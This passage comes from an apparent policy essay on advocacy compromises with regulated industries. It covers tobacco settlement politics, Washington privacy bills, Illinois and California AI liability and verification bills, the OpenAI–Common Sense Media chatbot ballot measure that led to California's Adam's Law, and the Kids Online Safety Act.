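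Myers's allies formed a coalition called ENACT, and their critics formed Save Lives, Not Tobacco. *Meeting with ENACT* (Reed, 1998), a memo for the White House chief of staff, listed leaders of the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association among those coming to discuss the legislation. California Healthline's *Koop Won't Lead Anti-Tobacco Campaign* reported that in October 1997 Koop refused to be ENACT's spokesman and complained that the groups were not "carrying the carrot out further in front of the horse". Myers replied that ENACT had endorsed President Clinton's proposals, just as Koop had, so it was hard to see how it was aiming low.

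By February 1998 Myers's side no longer supported the deal's central concession, immunity for the industry. Twenty health groups, including the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined Koop and Kessler in a letter to congressional leaders opposing immunity, according to California Healthline's *Health Groups Unite Against Immunity*. Oncology News International's *Health Groups Take United Stand on Tobacco Legislation* reported that the groups also largely adopted the Koop–Kessler recommendations.

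That agreement left open whether a limit on damages counted as immunity. The main Senate bill, by the Arizona Republican John McCain, capped what the companies would pay in lawsuits each year but didn't ban class actions. Public Citizen, which opposed any such deal, credited the bill with raising the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years, compared with 62 cents under the June terms. But it complained that penalties for failing to reduce teenage smoking would stop at $3.5 billion a year, so companies that reached the cap could keep profiting from sales to children.

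### Why the McCain bill failed

The bill would now cost the companies more and protect them less than the deal they had negotiated. In April 1998 they withdrew their support and paid for an advertising campaign that attacked the bill as a tax increase. In May the Senate removed the cap on lawsuit payments. On June 17 the bill's supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the bill died.

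In November the companies settled with 46 states instead. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop using cartoon characters in advertising and fund a foundation to discourage smoking. Four other states had already settled separately. Smokers kept their right to sue, but the FDA got no authority, because states can't give a federal agency new powers. Washington Monthly called the result "relatively toothless reforms and a pile of money". The states spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking.

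Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. The law let the agency set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, but not ban them or require companies to remove all the nicotine. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) traced the law to the failed settlement and noted that health groups had again worked out its terms with Philip Morris. But this compromise did not restrict smokers' product liability claims.

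### Pertschuk's verdict and its critics

Michael Pertschuk, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who trained consumer activists, blamed his own movement for the outcome. In his 2001 book *Smoke in Their Eyes* he asked how its leaders, "heroes all", "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". He thought Glantz and his followers had framed the deal as a betrayal and made it politically impossible to defend. Pertschuk admired what Glantz had done for the movement but thought he was incapable of compromise. In Pertschuk's view, compromising took more courage than continuing to fight. He also blamed Myers for leaving important health advocates uninformed at the start, when suspicion was easiest to spread.

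Shatenstein, who edited a tobacco news service, thought Pertschuk had treated this last point far too lightly. Myers had decided alone and in secret to attend the first meeting, on behalf of an organisation that was not yet well established. People who felt betrayed would not follow him later, whatever the terms. Shatenstein did not doubt Myers's good intentions, but called the book's contrast between a good Myers and a bad Glantz a disservice to the movement. He also noted that Pertschuk had detailed accounts from Koop, Kessler and other leading figures but none from Glantz.

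The sequence of events partly supports both men. The split probably did not kill the McCain bill directly, because most of the large health groups had united by the time it reached the Senate floor. But they had united around terms that the companies would not accept, and the campaign against Myers had made it hard for any health group to offer them better ones. Pertschuk's argument also assumes that Congress would have passed the June deal if the movement had supported it. Some members of Congress had their own objections to shielding cigarette companies, and others disliked the new spending, so the deal might have failed anyway.

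Later events have made the opponents' case look stronger than it did in 2001. A Florida jury in a class action found that the companies had concealed the dangers of smoking and awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. Higher courts threw out the award and broke up the class, but in 2006 the state's supreme court let former members sue separately and rely on the jury's main findings. Thousands sued, and many won. The June deal would have barred such class actions, so these cases would have been much harder to win.

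Twelve years later, the opponents also got federal regulation without giving up lawsuits. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans in each of those years, so the delay could have led to a great many deaths. How many depends on what the FDA would have done with its power, and its record since 2009 is mixed. Companies used the courts to keep graphic warnings off cigarette packs for more than a decade. The agency proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in 2025. The FDA might have moved faster if it had gained authority in 1998, but it would have faced the same companies and courts.

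Glantz and colleagues objected even to the 2009 law, for reasons that go beyond lawsuits. They argued that tobacco companies accept short-term losses to protect themselves in the long run. In 1965 Congress required warning labels on cigarettes but stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. The labels then helped the companies in court by letting them argue that smokers had known the risks. Glantz and colleagues thought that advocates should have reopened the terms of the 2009 bill after the 2008 election, since its sponsors had settled on them when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. But they welcomed the end of the 1965 limit on state advertising rules. That limit had lasted 44 years, a clear case of lock-in from a law that health advocates had considered progress.

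### Washington State's privacy bills

The same question stopped a privacy law in Washington State. The Washington Privacy Act, which the Democratic state senator Reuven Carlyle first introduced in 2019, would have covered nearly all personal data that large companies held about the state's residents. Residents could have asked companies to show, correct or delete their data, and could have refused targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Companies would have needed consent to use sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. Only the attorney general could have enforced these rights.

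Microsoft, which is based in the state, backed the bill. The ACLU of Washington opposed it because it thought that people should not have to ask companies to stop using their data, and that rights they could not defend in court were worth little. Microsoft would have had to follow the law, so it was not a safety advocate in this dispute, but Carlyle and other legislators who wanted stronger privacy rules also disagreed with the ACLU. The legislature's two chambers could not settle the matter.

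The Senate passed the bill by large margins in 2019, 2020 and 2021, but each time it failed in the House or in negotiations between the chambers. In 2020 the House version let people sue, and the Senate would not accept it. In 2021 a House committee tried a compromise under which people could ask a judge to stop a violation but could not collect damages. The ACLU was backing a rival bill with a full right to sue, and the House never voted on the compromise. Another attempt failed in 2022.

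In 2021, Virginia passed a law that closely followed Carlyle's bill, which Washington had rejected, including enforcement by the attorney general alone. Most of the roughly twenty states that have since passed broad privacy laws have done much the same. The ACLU's opposition may have kept a weak law out of Washington, but the same model became the national norm.

Washington legislators succeeded in passing a narrower law, the My Health My Data Act, in 2023. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion a year earlier, so data about a clinic visit or a search for abortion pills could become evidence in another state. The act covers health information that federal medical privacy law doesn't, including what apps, websites and advertisers collect or infer. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than a service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed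 authorization to sell it. The act also bars companies from setting up virtual boundaries around health care facilities to track visitors or send them advertisements.

| | Washington Privacy Act (failed 2019–22) | My Health My Data Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Nearly all personal data | Health data outside federal medical privacy law |
| Companies covered | Those handling large amounts of data | Companies of almost any size |
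| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general and injured people |

The right to sue under the new act is also limited, because it works through the state's general consumer protection law, which requires a person to show an injury to "business or property". Someone whose location near a clinic was sold may have suffered distress but no financial loss. The first lawsuit under the act came in February 2025, less than a year after its main duties took effect, and accused Amazon of collecting location data through software inside other companies' apps.

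It is hard to know whether Washington residents did better by waiting. They got a stronger law for their most sensitive data, but went several years without the weaker rights that the earlier bills would have given them over the rest. The abortion ruling created much of the pressure for the 2023 act, and opponents of the earlier bills could not have counted on it.

### A shield for AI disasters in Illinois

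In 2026 the Illinois legislature considered SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement.

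To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. It could also meet these conditions by having a similar protocol and either agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

Developers would have been better protected from lawsuits over larger disasters, even though the state has more reason to prevent those. If an attacker used a model to make a weapon that seriously injured 90 people, the victims could have sued the developer for carelessness under ordinary law. If the weapon seriously injured 100, they would have had to prove more than carelessness.

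Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local lobbying, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said that companies in highly dangerous activities are usually liable regardless of their state of mind, so a rule that excuses carelessness sets a very low standard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, considered the approach "pretty indefensible". Bullock called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

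An OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. In May the company reversed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state Senate that the company did not support the safe harbor and had been "silent" on it. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because the bill contributed to a common approach to frontier safety. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require any developer to publish a safety protocol. Publishing one was only a condition of the liability protection, so without the safe harbor the bill would have contained almost nothing to support.

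Both companies endorsed SB 315, the bill that became Illinois's audit law. It began as SB 3261, which Anthropic was already backing in April. As Munis described it, that bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The enacted law focuses on catastrophic risk and gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't take away the rights they had. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page, and the bill went no further that spring. Safety advocates do not seem to have split over the shield, probably because they would have gained so little from the bill in exchange.

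### California's protection for certified AI

California's SB 813 offered more protection from lawsuits, and it divided people who wanted safer AI. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 for Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed licensed private verifiers. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

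Twenty-one people, including academics and civil society experts on AI, supported the bill in a letter. They argued that the technology changes too fast for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards and keep them current. The bill did not require companies to take part, so it offered them legal protection as an incentive.

Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, asked McNerney to remove the shield. They pointed out that if a certified armed drone accidentally shot down an airliner, its developer would not have to pay, even if the state had already begun to withdraw the certifier's approval. They thought the state should regulate AI like other dangerous products. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies did not need the protection, because a company can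 already persuade a jury that it was careful by showing that it followed good safety standards. Industry groups, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill for different reasons, objecting to its vague standards and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed with most of the advocates' objections. It warned that certifiers paid by developers would compete by lowering their standards, as paid auditors tend to do. It also noted that the shield would protect companies that use a certified product. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The company would also have had a reason not to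 look for problems, because knowing about them might make its conduct look intentional. The shield would also have blocked families' claims under SB 243, the chatbot bill the committee had recently considered.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025. Under the new wording, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim introduced evidence of carelessness. In the committee's example, the family could have sued the car company as usual, because the presumption covered only developers. They could also have won against the developer with such evidence, which they would have needed in an ordinary negligence case anyway.

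By July 2026 an amendment had replaced even the presumption with a provision making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This is close to how the Consumer Attorneys had described existing law. The Alliance for Secure AI, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction now supported the bill, while Encode and the Secure AI Project were listed as "support if amended". Encode wanted the legislature to choose some members of the proposed standards commission, and McNerney agreed. The advocacy groups that had fought the shield no longer appeared among the opponents, but TechNet still did.

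Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first law of its kind in the country. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, drops the commission. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving verifiers. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, and no company has to hire one.

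Removing the shield won over the advocates but also removed the main reason for a company to seek verification. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that TechNet had already complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". A company may still want an approved verifier's endorsement to reassure customers, or because a later law or government contract requires it. But when New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software without giving them legal protection in return, many avoided doing so. California's verifiers may have few customers until the state makes verification compulsory.

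## Compromises written with the regulated company

An advocacy group can sometimes get a law sooner by writing it with a company than by campaigning against that company. The company knows its product, and its support may spare the law a veto or an expensive opposing campaign. In return, the company gets a say in its duties and who can enforce them. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, the children's media group, made such a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a California ballot measure about chatbots and children. Other child safety groups opposed it. By September the state had enacted a different law that used much of the measure's structure.

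### Two bills and a veto

The deal grew out of two bills from 2025. State senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

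Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight withdrew their support after the late amendments. The trade group TechNet recalled that legislators had already removed the outside audits required in early versions after companies objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

Common Sense Media sponsored the stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it hours after signing SB 243, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). He feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because a developer can rarely show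 that a model could never be led into a harmful conversation. Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

### From rival ballot measures to one

In October 2025, without waiting for that bill, Common Sense Media filed an initiative, a proposed law that goes to voters if enough of them sign a petition. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes it as tougher than AB 1064, with bans on certain chatbot behavior, mandatory audits and a right for harmed children to sue. In December OpenAI filed its own initiative, which largely repeated SB 243.

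Under a clause in each initiative, only the one with more votes would take effect if voters approved both. A parent who voted yes on both could therefore have helped the weaker one cancel the stronger one. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative. Technology companies could also spend heavily on a ballot fight. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others put $200 million into Proposition 22, which exempted them from giving their drivers full employment benefits.

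On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a merged measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that competing measures would confuse voters and that the country could not repeat its mistake with social media. His group called the measure the strongest of its kind in the United States and promised to pursue its goals through the legislature as well as the ballot (Common Sense Media, 2026).

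The measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages and give minors protective settings. Companies would also have had to assess the risks to children every year, reduce those risks, and undergo annual independent audits. The measure would have barred them from targeting advertising at children or selling children's data without a parent's consent. It would have given parents tools to limit use and, in most cases, an alert if a linked account showed a material risk of severe harm. All of this went beyond SB 243, and the audits restored a requirement that industry had removed from that bill.

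To get OpenAI's support, Common Sense Media agreed to a merged measure without its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation. The merged measure also left out the new damages that families could have won in court. According to Ballotpedia (2025), the group's original measure would have let the legislature amend it by a simple majority, while OpenAI's required two-thirds. The merged measure kept OpenAI's two-thirds requirement.

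Common Sense Media said that it had written the merged measure and that OpenAI supported it. The text is labelled as an amendment, and Ballotpedia's page for the merged measure also describes OpenAI's original provisions, so the two sides probably built it on OpenAI's filing. The concessions matter more than who wrote the text, and most of them favored the company.

### What the other groups objected to

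Eight child safety and technology groups made eight numbered objections in a February 4 letter to legislators (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). John Bennett, of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, also objected to how Common Sense Media had reached the deal. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that he told the public broadcaster KQED that Common Sense Media's Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying alongside him. Matthew Myers had caused similar resentment when he joined the tobacco talks in 1997. Bennett was also puzzled by the tactics, because advocates usually file a very strong initiative and use it as leverage in the legislature.

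On March 18 a broader coalition, including the research and advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked OpenAI in a letter to withdraw the measure entirely. The signatories noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote (EPIC, 2026).

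Their best-supported complaint was that the measure defined harm too narrowly. It required companies to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm", which it limited to significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The definition would not have covered a 14-year-old who spent months confiding in a chatbot, stopped seeing her friends and became depressed, but was never physically injured.

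The measure had separate rules on emotional dependence, but their wording weakened them. They required companies to prevent statements that would lead a child to believe the chatbot was human, and listed encouraging isolation from family as an example of such a statement. A company could have argued that the rules allowed a chatbot to encourage isolation if it openly described itself as software.

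The groups also objected to the limits on enforcement. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. Families could still have sued under SB 243's older provisions, or individually for actual harm under other state laws, so the measure would not have blocked an ordinary negligence claim over a child's death.

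Bennett and colleagues went further, warning that the measure appeared to prevent class actions over harm to children under any law. The text is less clear. It says that the attorney general's exclusive power does not stop a child from suing "in an individual capacity", and not as part of a class, but it does not expressly forbid class actions. A company's lawyers would surely have argued that voters meant to allow only individual lawsuits, and families would have had to fight over the point in court.

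Two of the letter's other claims look weaker. The signatories thought OpenAI would probably escape the limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit and the limits covered only businesses under the state's privacy law. But by then OpenAI had agreed with California and Delaware on a restructuring that put its business in a for-profit public benefit corporation. The signatories also feared that an exemption for AI used "solely for commercial use by business entities" might cover ChatGPT, but millions of people use it at home.

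### Why a ballot measure is harder to fix

A bad provision matters more in an initiative than in an ordinary law because it is harder to change. In California, the legislature needs voters' approval to amend a law they passed, unless the initiative waives that requirement, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Proposition 22 let legislators amend it only with a seven-eighths vote. The merged chatbot measure was more flexible, allowing amendments that passed each house by two-thirds, were signed by the governor, and were "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure".

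Padilla objected that this set the bar for revision too high. He and CalMatters described the measure as a constitutional amendment, which it was not, but his complaint also applies to the two-thirds rule. Two-thirds of California's 40 senators is 27, so a company would have needed only 14 to block a change, compared with 20 under majority rule. The rule would also have made it harder for companies to persuade legislators to weaken the measure, but that protection would have mattered more if the measure had been strong to begin with.

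The requirement that changes further the measure's purposes may have been a bigger obstacle than the two-thirds threshold. The chatbot law that California eventually passed easily exceeded two-thirds, with votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. But courts would have decided what the measure's purposes were, and one stated purpose was to have the attorney general enforce the rules. If legislators had later given families a right to sue, a company could have asked a judge to strike the change down, arguing that it replaced the voters' system of enforcement.

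Bennett suspected that OpenAI wanted a ballot measure because of this protection from later changes. OpenAI's motives are hard to know, and other advocates thought the company feared a ban on teenage users, like the bans other countries were adopting. Whatever the reason, Bennett and colleagues were right that AI changes too fast for a law that is hard to revise. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill, which only Congress could have tightened.

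### What California passed instead

The sponsors put the initiative on hold, and the deadline for qualifying for the November ballot passed on June 25. By July, Padilla was carrying a new bill, SB 1119, with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Bauer-Kahan's committee wrote that the bill sought to build on the initiative's framework. Both the bill and the initiative include risk assessments, published child safety policies, crisis protocols, parental controls and audits, and some of their definitions are nearly identical.

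Child safety groups had largely resolved their split. Common Sense Media supported SB 1119, and so did four of the eight groups behind the February letter. A fifth, the Children's Advocacy Institute, would support it if it were amended to include parts of a New York chatbot bill that built on AB 1064. CFT, an educators' union, wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

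The legislature passed the bill on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents, who allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him, called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in a statement from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs from the initiative in ways that favor both sides.

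| | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (never reached the ballot) | Adam's Law (signed September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to assess | Serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm; grave privacy intrusions; illegal discrimination |
| Who enforces the new duties | The attorney general | The attorney general and other public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents for some duties |
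| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them |
| Alerts to parents | The default for linked accounts, unless an alert would not be in the child's interest | Before any injury, the company may connect the child to a crisis line instead |
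| Audits | Every year, with the full report sent to the attorney general | Every two years, starting by 2029, with a summary sent to the attorney general |
| Later changes | Two-thirds vote, and only to further the measure's purposes | Ordinary majority vote |

The new definition of harm and the right to sue address the main objections in the February letter. The law also bans some conduct directly, such as expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It does not include the clear ban on simulated friendship that CFT wanted.

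On other points, the initiative was stronger than the law. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law's text lets a company choose between alerting a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a crisis line. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or been seriously hurt after conversations with the chatbot. The law therefore gives companies more discretion over these alerts than the initiative did, which Bennett and colleagues had already criticized for giving them too much.

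The audit requirements also became weaker. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, and the attorney general needs a reason to ask for a full report. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had recommended audits every two years, so not all of this was a concession to industry.

Amendments during the summer also narrowed the right to sue. In June the bill would have let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation and seek punitive damages. The final law doesn't mention punitive damages and allows lawsuits only over certain duties, including crisis protocols, default settings and harmful chatbot output. A family can't sue over a skipped risk assessment or the misuse of a child's data. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial losses must exceed $1,000.

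The new law may temporarily leave children with less protection. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminders, but the replacement rules do not start until July 1, 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the following year, and the new law sets no later date for the deletion, so the old rules seem to end six months before the new ones begin. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

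### How much credit the opponents deserve

Common Sense Media and OpenAI stopped pursuing the initiative after other groups criticized it, according to the Assembly committee. The February signatories had asked Bauer-Kahan and three other committee chairs to learn from the initiative's flaws and write more thorough legislation. Bauer-Kahan then helped write Adam's Law, which corrected several of those flaws. For example, the signatories had complained that the initiative let companies use their own age estimates instead of the state's new system, in which a phone or computer passes on the user's age range. Adam's Law requires companies to use the state's system first or treat everyone as a child.

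But the legislature would probably have acted anyway. Newsom had promised a bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and Padilla preferred legislation from the day the merger was announced. Business groups also preferred legislation. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless amended, but praised it for keeping the subject in the legislature, where everyone could take part. The sponsors also had practical reasons to stop. In early February, they had not begun collecting the more than 546,000 valid signatures they needed, which the state recommended submitting by mid-April.

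The opponents have a stronger claim to credit for some of the law's contents than for its existence. Some of the credit for the contents also belongs to Common Sense Media and to AB 1064, the source of much of the law's approach to harmful output. The abandoned deal gave legislators a detailed draft and publicly committed OpenAI to audits and age checks. Without it, Padilla and his colleagues might have faced a company still defending SB 243 as sufficient. Common Sense Media got a stronger law than the one it had agreed to, partly because its allies rejected the deal.

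### OpenAI's part in the final law

OpenAI kept its influence after the initiative stalled. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, won an exemption from most of the law, but it must still check users' ages and publish how it does so.

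A year earlier OpenAI had favored federal limits on state AI laws. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation, argues that public fear of AI means companies can no longer oppose every rule, so they have moved to "the driver's seat" (AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*). Companies that pay for safety controls also have a commercial reason to support rules, because they generally want their competitors to face the same costs, as the lawyer Kandi Parsons explained in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law*. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with built-in safeguards and parental controls, on August 18, two weeks before the bill passed.

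The company's support still has some value. A rule that makes every chatbot company do what the most careful one already does may protect many children. OpenAI's help may also have made the governor's signature more likely, and a company that has endorsed a law would find it awkward to challenge that law in court. Advocates should worry most about the provisions that would cost the company more than it already spends, such as those allowing lawsuits or requiring stricter audits. Those provisions were missing from the initiative or became weaker in the final bill.

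The legislature's main advantage was involving more people. Companies influenced both the initiative and SB 1119, but Common Sense Media settled the initiative's terms with OpenAI in private, and voters could only have accepted or rejected them. SB 1119 went through public hearings, where critics could propose changes and a committee had to respond in writing.

The end of that process was less open. On Friday, August 28, the lawmakers behind the bill narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report summarized in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman had any part in the changes. The legislature passed the bill the following Monday, so groups that disliked the new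 limits had one weekend to object.

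## A duty of care to children, and who enforces it

Adam's Law sets specific limits for chatbot companies, such as one hour per session for a child unless a parent changes it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which two US senators have been trying to pass since February 2022, would set a broader rule for social media. It would give platforms a duty of care to protect children from harms such as eating disorders. Child-safety groups and parents who blame social media for their children's deaths have campaigned for the bill. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups opposed it, though some dropped their opposition after the sponsors rewrote it.

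### What the duty asks of a platform

Suppose a 14-year-old searches for a diet on a video app, and the app recommends hundreds more diet videos until two in the morning. A ban on listed content, such as videos that praise anorexia, may not protect her, because each video could be harmless by itself. Under a duty of care, officials could examine the feed as a whole. If the company knew that its recommendations were making some girls ill and could easily have changed them, it probably failed to take reasonable care.

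Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the bill after meeting parents who had lost children. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), Blumenthal called it "a product design bill" and compared it to the rules that required seatbelts and airbags in cars. He said the sponsors had kept the duty of care flexible so that it could keep up with technology and require less of a startup than of Instagram.

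Flexibility also gives more power to whoever enforces the duty, because that official has to decide what counts as harm instead of applying a list of banned content that they can't easily expand. People disagree about what counts as harm much more over mental health than over car crashes.

If the duty covers mental health in general, a state attorney general who believes that online material for gay and transgender teenagers makes them ill can sue a platform for recommending a transgender teenager's video about starting hormones. The lawsuit might well fail. Section 230, a federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so a court should dismiss the case quickly, according to The 19th's *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). But the company earns very little from such videos and would have to pay lawyers to defend them,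 so it may find it cheaper to hide them from minors nationwide before anyone sues. Marshall Martinez, who runs the LGBTQ group Equality New Mexico, worried that companies would not offer something in his state that they had blocked in Texas.

Opponents had some reason to expect such lawsuits. In September 2022 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, appeared to endorse KOSA in an editorial claiming that technology companies turn children transgender. A few months later it said openly that it intended to use bills like KOSA to restrict transgender content. Blackburn told an interviewer that conservatives' priorities should include protecting children "from the transgender in this culture", and promoted KOSA in the same answer. Her office later said the two remarks were separate.

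### The 2022 bill

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022) would have made such a lawsuit easy to bring. It would have required platforms to "prevent and mitigate" risks to minors from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform", and "materials" would include users' posts and videos. The risks included the promotion of suicide and eating disorders, and "other matters that pose a risk to physical and mental health". Any state attorney general could have sued over any violation and sought damages as well as a court order.

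That November, more than 90 organizations signed a letter opposing the bill, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the LGBTQ media group GLAAD and the American Library Association. The Center for Democracy & Technology led the effort with two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Fight for the Future. They called the bill's aims laudable but thought companies could prevent such a vague set of harms only by filtering content, which computers do badly. Filters that schools and libraries installed to comply with an earlier federal law had blocked sex education and resources for LGBTQ teenagers, according to Fight for the Future's *More than 90 human rights and LGBTQ groups sign letter opposing KOSA* (2022). The groups were in a hurry because Democratic leaders were reportedly thinking of adding KOSA to a spending bill that Congress had to pass, on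 the grounds that KOSA was uncontroversial.

Congress passed the spending bill without KOSA. About two weeks after the letter, the sponsors had a new draft, which Sen. Blumenthal's office (2022) published. It no longer mentioned "materials" and instead required companies to take "reasonable measures" in the design and operation of their products. The drafters replaced "illegal drugs" with "narcotic drugs" because "illegal drugs" might have covered hormone treatment in states that ban it for minors. They also removed the word "grooming", which people increasingly use as a slur against gay people.

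But the draft still covered "mental health disorders" in general. Psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual includes gender dysphoria, the distress people can feel when their body does not match their sense of their gender. Transgender people often need this diagnosis to get treatment. The National Center for Transgender Equality feared that a duty to reduce every disorder in the manual would threaten information about gender dysphoria.

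### The rewrite of February 2024

Axios' *Advocates split on kids online safety bill LGBTQ+ impact* (2023) reported that Blumenthal had held meetings with a coalition of national LGBTQ groups and that by June 2023 some advocates were warming to the bill, while digital rights groups still thought it went too far. The National Center for Transgender Equality dropped its opposition that year.

On February 15, 2024, the sponsors published a text with two large changes. The duty of care now applied only to a platform's design features, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, could bring a case under it. State attorneys general lost that power, though they could still sue over other parts of the bill, such as missing safety settings.

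The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), the text that senators voted on that July, defines a design feature as anything that makes minors use a platform more often, for longer or more actively. Its examples include infinite scrolling, notifications and filters that alter a user's appearance. The bill lists five mental health harms (anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors). It does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for something. The hostile attorney general could no longer sue over the hormone video, and the FTC could do so only by connecting the video to a design feature and one of the listed harms.

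On the day the sponsors released the February text, seven national groups told Blumenthal that they would not oppose it. They included the Human Rights Campaign, GLAAD and The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people. In their letter, quoted by CT Mirror (2024), the groups wrote that "some early supporters" had boasted of planning to use the law against LGBTQ content. They thought the new text made this much less likely, but they did not endorse the bill, and their promise not to oppose it covered only that draft.

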